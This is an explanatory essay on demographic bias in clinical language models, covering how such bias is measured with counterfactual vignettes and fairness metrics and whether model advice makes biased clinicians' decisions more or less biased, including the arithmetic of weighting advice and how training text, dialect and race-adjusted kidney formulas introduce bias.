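# Bias in medical language models and its effect on biased clinicians

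## Clinical language models and what counts as bias

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A clinical language model is a large language model used in medicine, whether general-purpose or adapted to medical tasks. Doctors and nurses use these models to ask about drugs and diseases, summarize patients' records and draft notes. The models learn from human writing, including medical literature and patient records. That writing contains prejudices about patients, and clinicians have prejudices of their own. When a biased clinician consults a biased model, patients' treatment may become less equal, become more equal or stay much the same.

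### From text to medical advice

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous collection of text, which *Helpful, harmless, honest* (2025) summarizes as articles, books and websites. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage such as "the patient denies chest", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token, "pain", slightly more probable. Training reduces the sum of −log *p* over the whole collection, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token.

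Nobody programs medical rules into a language model. Isaac Kohane, who chairs the biomedical informatics department at Harvard, gave GPT-4 the case of a child born with ambiguous genitalia, one that might have stumped an experienced endocrinologist, and it did very well. It astonished him, according to Harvard Medical School's *Machine healing*, that "it's just trained to predict the next word". This training matters for bias because a program that learns to predict what people write about medicine also learns to predict what they write about different kinds of patients.

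A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, which they call fine-tuning or post-training. *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations* (2026) uses "fine-tuning" for any later training that updates the weights of a pretrained model. This is how a general model becomes a medical one, for instance through training on questions paired with correct answers.

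Another kind of fine-tuning relies on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. The method came from games and robotics, where people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the program did, according to *Helpful, harmless, honest*. It is still in use. In its July 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes pretraining followed by post-training toward a written statement of values, and says that it uses crowd workers to choose between answers and test the model for safety. Paid raters' preferences therefore influence a model, in addition to the books and websites it was trained on.

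The last ingredient is the prompt, the text the model receives when someone uses it. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool in Duke University's health system. A clinician opens a patient's chart and types an instruction such as "summarize this admission". Scout then searches the notes, laboratory results, medications and imaging reports, and returns an answer with a citation for every claim. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation because the system retrieves documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer.

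*Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (2025), a tutorial for clinicians, warns that minor changes in a prompt's wording, structure or tone can markedly change the output. The details in a clinical prompt can also change the answer. They often include the patient's age and sex, and sometimes race or housing status. The prompt may also contain phrases from colleagues' earlier notes and the diagnosis the clinician already suspects.

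### What clinicians use the models for

The largest count of actual use concerns OpenEvidence, a platform that searches the medical literature and drafts a summary with sources. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports the results, which appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026 and cover some 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of their 270 million queries, 51.9 percent were about clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, while diagnosis accounted for 13.9 percent. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), between 35 and 88 percent of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field, where a clinician is least able to spot a bad answer. Three OpenEvidence employees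 co-wrote the study, which did not measure whether the answers were right or how they affected patients.

Surveys cover a wider range of tools. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 72 percent of physicians reported using AI in their practice. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39 percent. Thirty percent used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28 percent to summarize charts, and 17 percent to assist with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of physicians were using AI daily by November, based on a survey by Doximity, a company that sells its own AI products to doctors.

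Duke's Scout had 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks in its first eleven months. An earlier randomized trial found that it cut task time by 37.6 percent, which may partly explain its popularity. Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, but a summary that leaves out a symptom can still influence a decision. Young and Matthews (2026) note in *EQUITRIAGE* that hospitals are also piloting language models for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Spichak observes in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that there is little independent evidence on whether either general-purpose or specialized models improve patients' health.

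### When a difference between patients is bias

Treating two patients differently is often good medicine. A 75-year-old man with chest pain is at higher risk than a 25-year-old man with the same pain, so a triage nurse has a medical reason to rate the older man as more urgent. Sex can also be medically relevant, since doctors consider pregnancy when assessing abdominal pain in young women but not in men.

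By contrast, women having heart attacks face delays that their condition does not justify. Young and Matthews review decades of evidence that women with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, wait longer for evaluation, get less thorough workups and receive lower urgency ratings than men with equivalent presentations.

A *gap* is a difference in treatment or accuracy between groups of patients whose medical facts are the same. *Bias* is a gap that the medical facts do not justify. The definition does not depend on motive, so a well-meaning clinician or a program without intentions can have such a gap.

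Some differences in how a model treats groups are hard to classify as bias. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) found that OpenEvidence was consistent across groups on triage, workup and treatment but suggested mental-health screening far more often for some groups, especially unhoused patients. A defender could point to higher rates of mental illness among unhoused people, and a critic could answer that nothing in the individual case had changed. They could agree on all the data and still disagree, because how far a group's average counts as a medical fact about one of its members is a matter of judgment.

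All of this concerns *demographic* bias, which depends on who the patient is. Psychologists also study *cognitive* biases, habits of faulty reasoning that can affect any case. One example is anchoring, in which people hold on to a first impression despite later evidence against it. Anchoring doesn't depend on the patient's sex or race, but it can carry a demographic bias from one step of care to the next.

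Suppose that 100 women and 100 men have the same heart problem, and that whoever sees them first writes down "anxiety" for 30 of the women and 10 of the men. The numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic, since a review that Young and Matthews cite found clinicians more likely to attribute women's pain to psychological causes. If the next doctor assesses every patient afresh and gets every case right, all 40 errors disappear. If the doctor instead anchors on the first diagnosis and misses half the errors in each group, 15 women and 5 men remain misdiagnosed. The misdiagnosis rate is then ten percentage points higher for women, even though the doctor anchored equally strongly for both groups.

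Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, works in the same way. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article for doctors, describes it as following the machine even when it is wrong. A clinician who defers to a model equally for every patient will pass on any difference in the model's errors between patient groups.

### Three measures that can disagree

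Most experiments in this field use *vignettes*, short written or filmed patient cases. Young and Matthews built theirs from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. Each one lists a first name, age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications, and ends with a request to rate the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The first names are invented because the records contain none.

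Vignettes allow a *counterfactual test*, in which researchers present the same case twice, changing only the patient's identity, and compare the answers. Young and Matthews swapped only the sex and first name in 9,346 cases. They excluded 22 others, such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, in which a swap would have made no medical sense. The result is a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes.

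*Equal average treatment*, which statisticians call demographic parity, requires only that each group receive a given decision equally often. For triage, the measure is the difference between the shares of women and men that the model rates as urgent.

*Equal accuracy* compares the model's ratings with what patients actually needed. One version, equalized odds, compares the share of real emergencies the model catches in each group and the share of non-emergencies it wrongly flags. Another version, calibration, checks whether, among patients with the same rating, equal shares of women and men turned out to need, for example, hospital admission.

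A model can pass one of these and fail another. For example, a model might rate 100 invented cases, 40 of them emergencies, once with a woman as the patient and once with a man. If it rates 40 of the women and 40 of the men as urgent, it treats them equally on average. But it might rate only 30 of the emergencies as urgent in both versions, the other ten only when the patient is a man, and ten harmless cases only when the patient is a woman. Its rating would then depend on the patient's sex in 20 of the 100 cases, and it would catch all 40 emergencies among the men but only 30 among the women.

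A model can also serve women worse even if changing "woman" to "man" in a record never alters its output. For example, a model might recognize only heart attacks with typical symptoms. If a hospital sees 100 women and 100 men, with 40 heart attacks in each group, and 36 of the men's but only 28 of the women's are typical, the model misses 4 heart attacks in men and 12 in women. Even a flawless model fails on equal average treatment if one group is sicker than the other.

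| Invented model | Answers that change with the patient's sex | Rated urgent (women / men) | Emergencies caught (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed by the patient's sex | 20% | 40% / 40% | 75% / 100% |
| Misses untypical symptoms | 0% | 28% / 36% | 70% / 90% |
| Flawless, but more men are emergencies | 0% | 30% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

Young and Matthews cite a theorem by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showing that when two groups have different rates of a condition, a model cannot be calibrated for both and also have equal error rates for both, except in degenerate cases. Someone therefore has to decide whether calibration or equal error rates matter more.

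The tests for bias also disagree on real models. Young and Matthews tested five, all smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. For one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, the shares of women and men rated highly urgent differed by only 2.4 percentage points, and the two sexes' admission rates at each urgency level differed by at most 1.3 points. Both figures are within the limits the researchers had set in advance, so an auditor who looked only at averages and calibration would have passed the model. In the counterfactual test, however, the answer changed in 12 percent of pairs, and the woman got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man, or roughly 82 times per 1,000 pairs compared with 38.

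A high flip rate can also reflect instability rather than bias. Nemotron-3-Super, another of the five, changed its answer in 43.8 percent of pairs. But when the researchers removed name, age and sex, which should leave the two versions of a case identical, its answers still differed in 63.5 percent of pairs, so much of its flip rate is probably instability. The same step cut Gemini-3-Flash's rate from 11.7 to 0.5 percent, which shows that the patient's identity was causing the changes. DeepSeek's flip rate hardly moved, but its changes fell two to one against women when identity was included and evenly on both sides when it was removed. For an unstable model, the direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number.

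Vignettes also leave out much of what a nurse notices when a patient arrives, such as how she looks and breathes, whether she can walk, and what her companion reports. A counterfactual test can also miss bias that is already in the record. If a clinician took a woman's pain less seriously and wrote two words about it instead of the paragraph a man would have got, both versions of her case contain the same two words, and the model can give identical answers.

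## Three answers: more biased, less biased, or no different

Counterfactual tests like those of Young and Matthews measure a model working alone. In a hospital, a clinician reads the model's answer and then decides, so there are three gaps to distinguish. The *clinician's gap* is the difference in how a clinician treats two groups of patients without the model. The *model's gap* is the difference in what the model recommends for the two groups. The *pair's gap* is the difference in how the clinician treats them after consulting the model. *Amplification* means that the pair's gap is larger than the clinician's gap. Some researchers expect amplification, some expect the gap to shrink, and others have concluded that it stays about the same.

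### More biased

Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expects language models to amplify clinicians' bias. In a 2016 experiment, 222 medical students and residents read one case about a white patient and one about a Black patient and rated each patient's pain on a ten-point scale. They also said how far they agreed with false statements about race, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Rodman and Brototo Deb, a resident physician, ran a similar test on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, both now old models. The rate of false beliefs was 24 percent for Gemini Pro, 12 percent for the trainees and 9 percent for GPT-4, according to *All Too Human* (Mitchell, 2024), the hospital's account of the work.

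Rodman told Mitchell that if a model has the same biases as its users, it will make them more confident in those biases and get them to "double down on what they're doing". A doctor who suspects that a Black patient is exaggerating their pain, and then sees a low pain estimate from the model, will feel that a second party has checked the case. But the model learned from the same medical culture as the doctor, so its agreement is weak evidence.

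He adds that, in his team's research, clinicians tend to follow a model when it confirms what they think and ignore it when it offers something better. If that is right, even a model with little bias would do little good, because clinicians would ignore its corrections.

The evidence that the models shared the trainees' bias is mixed. Mitchell writes that both humans and models underassessed Black patients' pain. The paper's own wording, quoted in Pain News Network's *Racial Myths About Pain Are Embedded in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is narrower: the models rated pain similarly across races but underestimated it in Black patients "in the presence of false beliefs". Deb and Rodman also warn of automation bias, which seems to conflict with the claim that clinicians ignore corrections, since someone who defers to a machine should accept its corrections. Both could be true if clinicians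 defer mostly when they are unsure or when the advice suits them.

### Less biased

Several physicians have argued the opposite. *Should We Rely on AI to Help Avoid Bias in Patient Selection* (Binkley, Kemp and Scully, 2022) is about surgeons' decisions not to operate. Surgeons turn away patients they consider too frail, based partly on what many of them call the eyeball test. A Black woman who took public transportation and walked several blocks to the surgeon's office may look sicker than a white woman with equally severe lung disease who came by car. Studies have found that surgeons judge similar illnesses to be more severe in Black patients and offer them aggressive treatment less often.

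Binkley and colleagues want software to estimate each patient's risk from the medical record, so that the estimate does not depend on the eyeball test or on a surgeon's worry about his or her own complication statistics. The software could also track which patients surgeons decline, which would expose any pattern in the refusals. Binkley and colleagues had purpose-built risk calculators in mind. A language model reads the surgeon's notes, so the word "frail" in a note could make its estimate depend on the eyeball test again.

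One widely cited program predicted patients' future health needs from their past medical spending. Black patients had used less care than equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. A surgical calculator could be wrong in a similar way if it attributed every complication to the patient and none to the hospital.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped uncover the spending problem, drew an optimistic lesson from it. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), he reports that his team built a prototype without the bias and offered health systems free help building their own, which many accepted. By contrast, training people to overcome implicit bias has had a modest effect at best. On this view, the model's current gap matters less than how fast engineers can reduce it.

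Charlotte Blease, a health researcher at Uppsala University, applies the same reasoning to doctors. In *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, she concedes that GPT-4 recommended fewer scans for Black patients than for white ones in a 2024 study. But she thinks critics forget how biased the existing system is, and that removing bias from AI is probably "a more achievable goal than debiasing doctors' split-second decisions". Ridley reports in *Can AI help improve racial disparities in healthcare?* that the physicians Said Ibrahim and Peter Pronovost also urge the medical profession to embrace AI and use it explicitly to advance equity, provided developers use diverse data and watch for unintended effects.

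Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, thinks some models are already even-handed enough to help. His team took 40 pain cases and made a version of each for every combination of six racial categories and two sexes, for a total of 480 cases. GPT-4 and Gemini made the same opioid recommendations regardless of race or sex, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*. Succi describes such models as a "second set of eyes" for doctors, who often undertreat pain in Black patients.

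Succi and Rodman reached very different conclusions from similar models and the same medical subject because they measured different things. A model can repeat a myth about skin thickness when asked about biology and still recommend the same drug for everyone, and the pair's gap depends on the recommendation.

Models could also reduce bias without advising on treatment. In *Using large language models to promote health equity*, Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) propose using them to find prejudice in clinicians' notes, where they can detect tone and stereotypes that a keyword search would miss. The group thinks researchers have neglected such uses. Of the 33 papers about equity in a sample of language-model papers, 28 dealt with harms and 5 with opportunities.

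Sam Amirfar, an administrator at a Brooklyn hospital that serves many poor patients, hopes AI will bring consistent care to places that lack it. But Amirfar (2026), in *I Hope You Are Doing Well*, also fears rich hospitals will get the better models. That would widen the differences between hospitals even if every doctor became fairer.

### No different

Ethan Goh and his colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere hold that a model can improve care without changing the gap between patient groups. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues report that physicians' accuracy rose by 18 percentage points with GPT-4's help, whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman. They conclude that AI can assist physicians "while maintaining equitable care across patient demographics". Stanford HAI's *Doctors Receptive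 to AI Collaboration in Simulated Clinical Case without Introducing Bias* (2024) presents the result as a sign that doctors collaborate with the tool rather than resist it.

The reasoning behind this answer is that clinicians respond to the medical content of the advice. "Send this patient to the emergency department" is equally persuasive whoever the patient is, so good advice improves everyone's care by a similar amount. Any prejudice the clinician has remains. Goh and colleagues warn against generalizing about bias from their one case. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a review that cites the trial, says AI's role in reducing physicians' bias "remains uncertain".

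### The arithmetic of taking advice

Let *H* be the clinician's gap and *M* the model's gap. Let *w* be the weight on advice, meaning the share of disagreements in which the clinician gives way to the model. If *w* is the same for every patient and every kind of advice, then

pair's gap = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wM*.

A hypothetical clinician treats 800 of 1,000 patients in group A and 700 of 1,000 equally sick patients in group B, so *H* is 10 percentage points. An unbiased model, working independently of the clinician, advises treatment for 750 patients in each group. In group A, it advises against treating 200 of the clinician's 800 and in favor of treating 150 of the other 200. If the clinician follows the model in 40 percent of these disagreements, 80 patients lose treatment and 60 gain it, so 780 are treated. In group B, the model advises against treating 175 of the clinician's 700 and in favor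 of treating 225 of the other 300, so 70 patients lose treatment, 90 gain it, and 720 are treated. The gap falls from 10 points to 6, which matches the formula, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The gap narrows partly because fewer people in group A receive treatment. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether those patients needed it, which the gap alone doesn't show.

Since the formula is an average, the pair's gap always lies between *H* and *M*. A model with a 20-point gap would raise this clinician's gap to 14, so a model that is more biased than its user amplifies the user's bias. A model with a 10-point gap would leave the clinician's gap at 10, however much the clinician trusted it. A model that favored group B by 10 points would cut the gap to 2, because the two biases would partly cancel.

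This is a problem for the simplest reading of Rodman's argument. If a clinician averages their own opinion with that of an equally biased model, the bias does not grow. Ignoring the model's corrections does not increase it either, because a clinician who rejects the model's view in every disagreement makes the same decisions as before, and the gap stays at *H*. The pair can end up more biased than both of its members only if the clinician does something other than average the two opinions.

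### How a pair can become more biased than either member

One possibility is *selective acceptance*, or following advice more often when it agrees with what one already thinks. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* studies a version of this in which citizens and officials adopt an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype.

Suppose the same clinician, using the same unbiased model, defers only to "treat" advice for group A and only to "do not treat" advice for group B, again in 40 percent of such disagreements. In group A, 60 patients gain treatment and none lose it, so 860 are treated. In group B, 70 lose treatment and none gain it, so 630 are treated. The gap is now 23 points, more than twice the gap when the clinician works alone, although the model handles the two groups identically. The clinician may not notice the problem, since every change followed the advice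 of an unbiased model.

The example depends on the model and the clinician disagreeing often and in both directions. If they instead agreed as much as their totals allow, the model's 750 patients in group A would all be among the clinician's 800, and its 750 in group B would include all of the clinician's 700. The model would then never advise extra treatment in group A or less treatment in group B. The selective clinician would reject the model's advice whenever they disagreed, and the gap would stay at 10. So if models and clinicians make the same mistakes because they learned from the same sources, as Rodman fears, clinicians have fewer chances to accept advice selectively.

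*Steering* is a change in the model's answer caused by what the clinician has told it, for example that "this is probably anxiety". It also means that averaging the gaps the clinician and the model have when working alone no longer gives the pair's gap. If each has a gap of 10 points alone and the clinician's wording adds 5 points to the model's, the advice on the screen has a gap of 15. With *w* at 0.4, the pair's gap is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12. An auditor who tested the model without the clinician's wording would measure 10 points and predict no change.

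Amplification occurs only when the model's own gap plus the steering exceeds the clinician's gap. If the model's own gap were zero, the same 5 points of steering would give the pair a gap of 8 points, which is larger than the 6 points without steering but still smaller than the gap of the clinician alone.

| Invented case | Group A treated | Group B treated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 80% | 70% | 10 |
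| Unbiased model, clinician gives way equally | 78% | 72% | 6 |
| Unbiased model, selective acceptance | 86% | 63% | 23 |
| Equally biased model, no steering | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Equally biased model, steering adds 5 points | 81% | 69% | 12 |

Overconfidence might also do harm over several decisions, which is perhaps the best reading of Rodman's phrase "double down". Suppose a clinician's first impressions have a gap of 15 points, and second thoughts, prompted by things like a colleague's question or a return visit, normally reduce it to 10. If the model's agreement prevents half of those second thoughts, the final gap is 12.5. The first impressions are unchanged, so an experiment that ended with the first decision would miss the effect.

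### Accuracy, and who benefits from good advice

The examples so far concern how often patients receive treatment. The same reasoning applies to how often decisions are right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a person's accuracy with advice as the sum of three parts: cases in which both the person and the AI are right, cases in which the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and cases in which the person is wrong and accepts right advice. In symbols, it is

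*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*qh*,

where *p* is the person's accuracy alone and *q* is the AI's. The person accepts a share *h* of the AI's right corrections and a share *f* of its wrong ones.

In a hypothetical example, a clinician is right about 80 percent of patients in group A and 70 percent in group B, and a model is right about 80 percent in both. If the clinician accepts half of the model's right corrections and a fifth of its wrong ones, accuracy rises to 84.8 percent for group A and 79.2 percent for group B. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6 because the model has more mistakes to correct in group B. If the clinician accepts only a tenth of the right corrections about group B, but still a fifth of the wrong ones, accuracy for that group falls to 69.6 percent and the gap grows to 15.2 points.

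An even-handed clinician with an even-handed model should therefore not normally produce equal gains for both groups. Equal gains here would require the clinician to accept about a third of the model's right corrections about group B, compared with half of those about group A. The gap can therefore stay unchanged even when the model would have reduced it, because the clinician accepts a smaller share of its corrections for patients in group B.

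Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, let the weight a person gives to advice vary by type of patient. In one of their invented examples, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Alone, they are off by 1.15 grades on one type of record and 0.35 on another, while the algorithm is off by 0.2 and 0.8. For each type, the doctors put three quarters of the weight on whichever is more accurate, their own judgment or the algorithm's. Their errors become 0.44 and 0.46, which nearly closes the original gap of 0.8 grades. This is about the best outcome optimists could hope for, but the error for the second type of patient still rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that a pair that is more accurate on average than both of its members cannot improve on the unaided human for every type of patient.

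In another of their examples, the pair has a wider gap than either the human or the algorithm. The human's gap is 0.80, the algorithm's is 0.83 and the pair's is 0.84, although the pair makes smaller errors on average than either. Nobody in this example is prejudiced. The gap widens slightly because the person sensibly relies almost entirely on the algorithm for patients it serves very well and only about half on it for patients it serves badly. The proof also shows that if the human is more accurate for the patients whom the pair serves worst and the algorithm is more accurate for those whom the pair serves best, or vice versa, the pair's gap cannot exceed the larger of the two original gaps.

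### When unbiased advice leaves the bias alone

A less obvious weakness of the averaging formula gives the "no different" answer its best theoretical support. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a person who overestimates the difference between two groups, then sees a machine's prediction and updates that estimate by the rules of probability. The result depends heavily on whether the prediction takes the group into account.

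Suppose a doctor believes that, among patients with certain symptoms, 25 percent of men and 15 percent of women are having a heart attack. The true figure is 30 percent for both. A tool ignores sex and reports a single figure of 30 percent for all such patients. The doctor gives this figure a weight of 0.4 and raises the overall estimate from 20 to 24 percent. But the tool's answer doesn't contradict the belief that men are at higher risk, so the doctor now estimates 29 percent for men and 19 for women, which is still a gap of 10 points. If the tool instead reports separate figures of 30 percent for men and 30 percent for women, the same doctor arrives at 27 and 21, and the gap falls to 6.

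In the simplest version of their model, the pair's gap with group-specific advice is

(*σ*²*δ* + ½*nτ*²*Δ*) / (*σ*² + ½*nτ*²).

Here *δ* is the difference the person initially believes exists, and *Δ* is the true difference. The machine learned from *n* people, *σ*² measures how much individuals vary, and *τ*² measures how unsure the person is initially. This is the same averaging formula as before, with *δ* as the clinician's gap, *Δ* as the model's, and a weight of ½*nτ*² / (*σ*² + ½*nτ*²). The weight grows with more data behind the advice and shrinks toward zero as the person's initial certainty increases. With group-blind advice, the pair's gap is *δ*, however much data there is.

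Removing race and sex from the prompt could therefore make a model's answers equal without changing the clinician's bias. But the result assumes that the machine learned from unbiased data and that the person reasons well and wants to be accurate. A language model that has learned the doctor's false belief would repeat it if told the patient's sex. Doctors also seldom see what the model would have answered for a patient of the other sex, so they may not realize that it already took sex into account.

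Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 people recruited online, who guessed how well others had done on a mathematics test. Each participant saw a test-taker's age, gender and education, and an average score for other test-takers. When the average combined men's and women's scores, participants guessed on the whole that men had done better, although women had actually done better. The difference in their guesses disappeared when the averages were separated by gender.

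The preliminary results also show that participants rated women and men of similar age and education about equally when given the combined averages, but rated the women higher when given the separate averages. The extra information made participants' estimates of women's scores more accurate, but it also led them to treat similar profiles less alike. Anyone who applies the model to medicine has to decide which of these two results matters.

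To get equal decisions from a biased person, a tool might have to give unequal advice. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) works through the case of a judge who is more lenient toward women. For a woman and a man to both receive a final score of 0.4, the algorithm has to recommend 0.27 for her and 0.64 for him. By the averaging formula, if a clinician has a 10-point gap against group B and defers to the model 40 percent of the time, the model would need a 15-point gap in group B's favor to cancel it. A hospital seems unlikely to approve a tool that deliberately exaggerates how much some patients need treatment.

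The weight a clinician gives to advice can also depend on when they see it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites two studies in which people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its recommendation at the start than if they first made a provisional judgment. The weight can also differ between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) points out that unbiased output still leads to unequal decisions if people override it more often for one group than another.

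### The questions that decide between the answers

Most of the disagreement is about things researchers can measure, namely how large the model's gap is on realistic cases, how large the clinician's gap is to begin with, and whether both gaps favor the same patients. If current models are clearly less biased than the clinicians who use them, averaging their judgments helps patients.

The effect of a model's bias depends on how often clinicians change a decision because of the model, and whether they follow biased advice as readily as good advice. If they gave its advice almost no weight, its bias would have almost no effect on their decisions, helpful or harmful.

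Rodman's prediction depends heavily on two questions. The first is whether the model's answer shifts toward the clinician's typed opinion or the tone of earlier notes, and whether it shifts more for some patients than for others. The second is whether clinicians accept corrections equally for every patient group, both when the advice is to do more and when it is to do less. If there is no such shift and no uneven acceptance, a model that merely shares the clinician's bias leaves an immediate decision no more biased than before.

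Finally, researchers can test the three answers directly by comparing the gap for the same kind of clinician with and without the model. They need enough clinicians and cases to tell a gap of 10 points from one of 6 or 12.

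## How human writing puts bias into a model

Bias can enter a clinical language model from general web text, the medical literature, patients' records, past treatment decisions and later tuning. In some studies, researchers changed a model's training and its answers changed, which shows cause and effect. In many others, they found similar prejudices in a model's answers and in human writing, and inferred that the model had learned them from the writing.

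### Associations in general text

A model that learns to predict the next word also learns which words tend to appear together. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed this process in open models whose developers had saved copies at many points during training. They gave each copy pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and counted how often it assigned the stereotyped version a higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50 percent. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model, the score rose most sharply in roughly the first 7 percent of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring basic language skills, and then stayed fairly level.

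To check whether the stereotypes came from the text, they measured how strongly the training data linked the words in each sentence. They used pointwise mutual information,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often two words appear near each other, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are how often each appears at all. The result is zero if the words meet only as often as chance would predict. In untrained models, this measure had no relationship to the model's preferences. Early in training a relationship appeared, and it lasted: the models leaned toward a stereotype more when the text linked its words more strongly.

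That is only a correlation. Better evidence of cause comes from 25 models that developers trained in the same way on different mixtures of text. Leaving the discussion site Reddit out of one mixture brought the gender scores closer to 50 percent on both tests that Yahia and colleagues used, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. The choice of text therefore seems to affect bias, though not in a way a developer could easily predict. Some of the variation may be chance. On one test, overall scores ranged from 61.0 to 63.5 percent across five mixtures, while changing only the random seed, which sets things like initial weights, produced a standard deviation of 0.8 points in a smaller model. *How far can bias go?* (2024) concludes more firmly that imbalances in pretraining text greatly influence a model's behavior and that the model can even amplify them.

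Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted how often words for race and gender appeared within 50 words of the names of 18 diseases in RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens that imitates the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. Only 8 percent of disease mentions had a race term nearby. Of those race terms, 46 percent were terms for Black people, who make up 12 percent of the US population. Two likely reasons are that writers often mention race only when the patient isn't white, and that "black" is also a color.

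Hansen and colleagues then compared the text with patients invented by GPT-4. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had asked the model to write 1,000 cases of each disease for *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. The patterns matched only in part. For high blood pressure, the text slightly overrepresented Black patients, while GPT-4 overrepresented them massively. For tuberculosis, GPT-4 overrepresented Hispanic patients, although the text underrepresented them. Simple counts therefore don't fully explain GPT-4's output, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may connect race with illness through a third idea, such as poverty. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders cannot trace the link directly.

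The exaggeration may partly come from the task itself. If someone asks a model for a typical lupus patient a hundred times, a woman is the most likely guess each time, so the model may describe a hundred women even though some lupus patients are men. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same exaggeration in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that reason before answering. Across the 18 diseases, the share of Black patients in the invented cases exceeded the real share by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. In a small sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the model justified its choice of patient with phrases like "more prevalent in" but never cited rates.

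### Prejudice triggered by dialect alone

A model can also treat a group differently even when the prompt doesn't name that group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this with African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in the dialect and translated each into standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and compared how probable adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy" were as the next word. They got similar results with tweets in the two dialects that didn't match in meaning.

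The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". White Americans had used the same three words to describe Black people in surveys in 1933 and 1951.

The models' associations with the dialect were on average more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. Yet when Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, it produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

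The dialect also affected decisions. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of speakers of standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent of speakers of standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against nonstandard English could not explain the stereotypes.

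Because the paired tweets had the same meaning, the experiment shows that dialect caused the difference in the answers. It doesn't show where the prejudice came from, since nobody retrained a model on different text. Hofmann and colleagues point to web text as the source, which includes mocking imitations of Black speech. They argue that developers recognize open racism and filter it out, but have no such filter for prejudice about dialect. The models they tested are now old, and they didn't test medical decisions. But clinical language models do receive dialect when a note quotes a patient or a patient writes a message.

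### Discredited medicine in the literature

Medical writing contains errors that were once official. A well-known example is a formula that estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that the formula's developers added race in 1999 because "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons", and calls this a misconception without evidence. A 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, and a 2021 version dropped race.

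The multiplier could delay care for Black patients. Suppose a clinic refers patients to a kidney specialist when the estimate falls below 30, and the formula gives 27 before any adjustment for race. The clinic would refer a white patient with that result. A Black patient with the same blood test would have an adjusted estimate of 27 × 1.159 = 31.3, so the clinic would not refer them.

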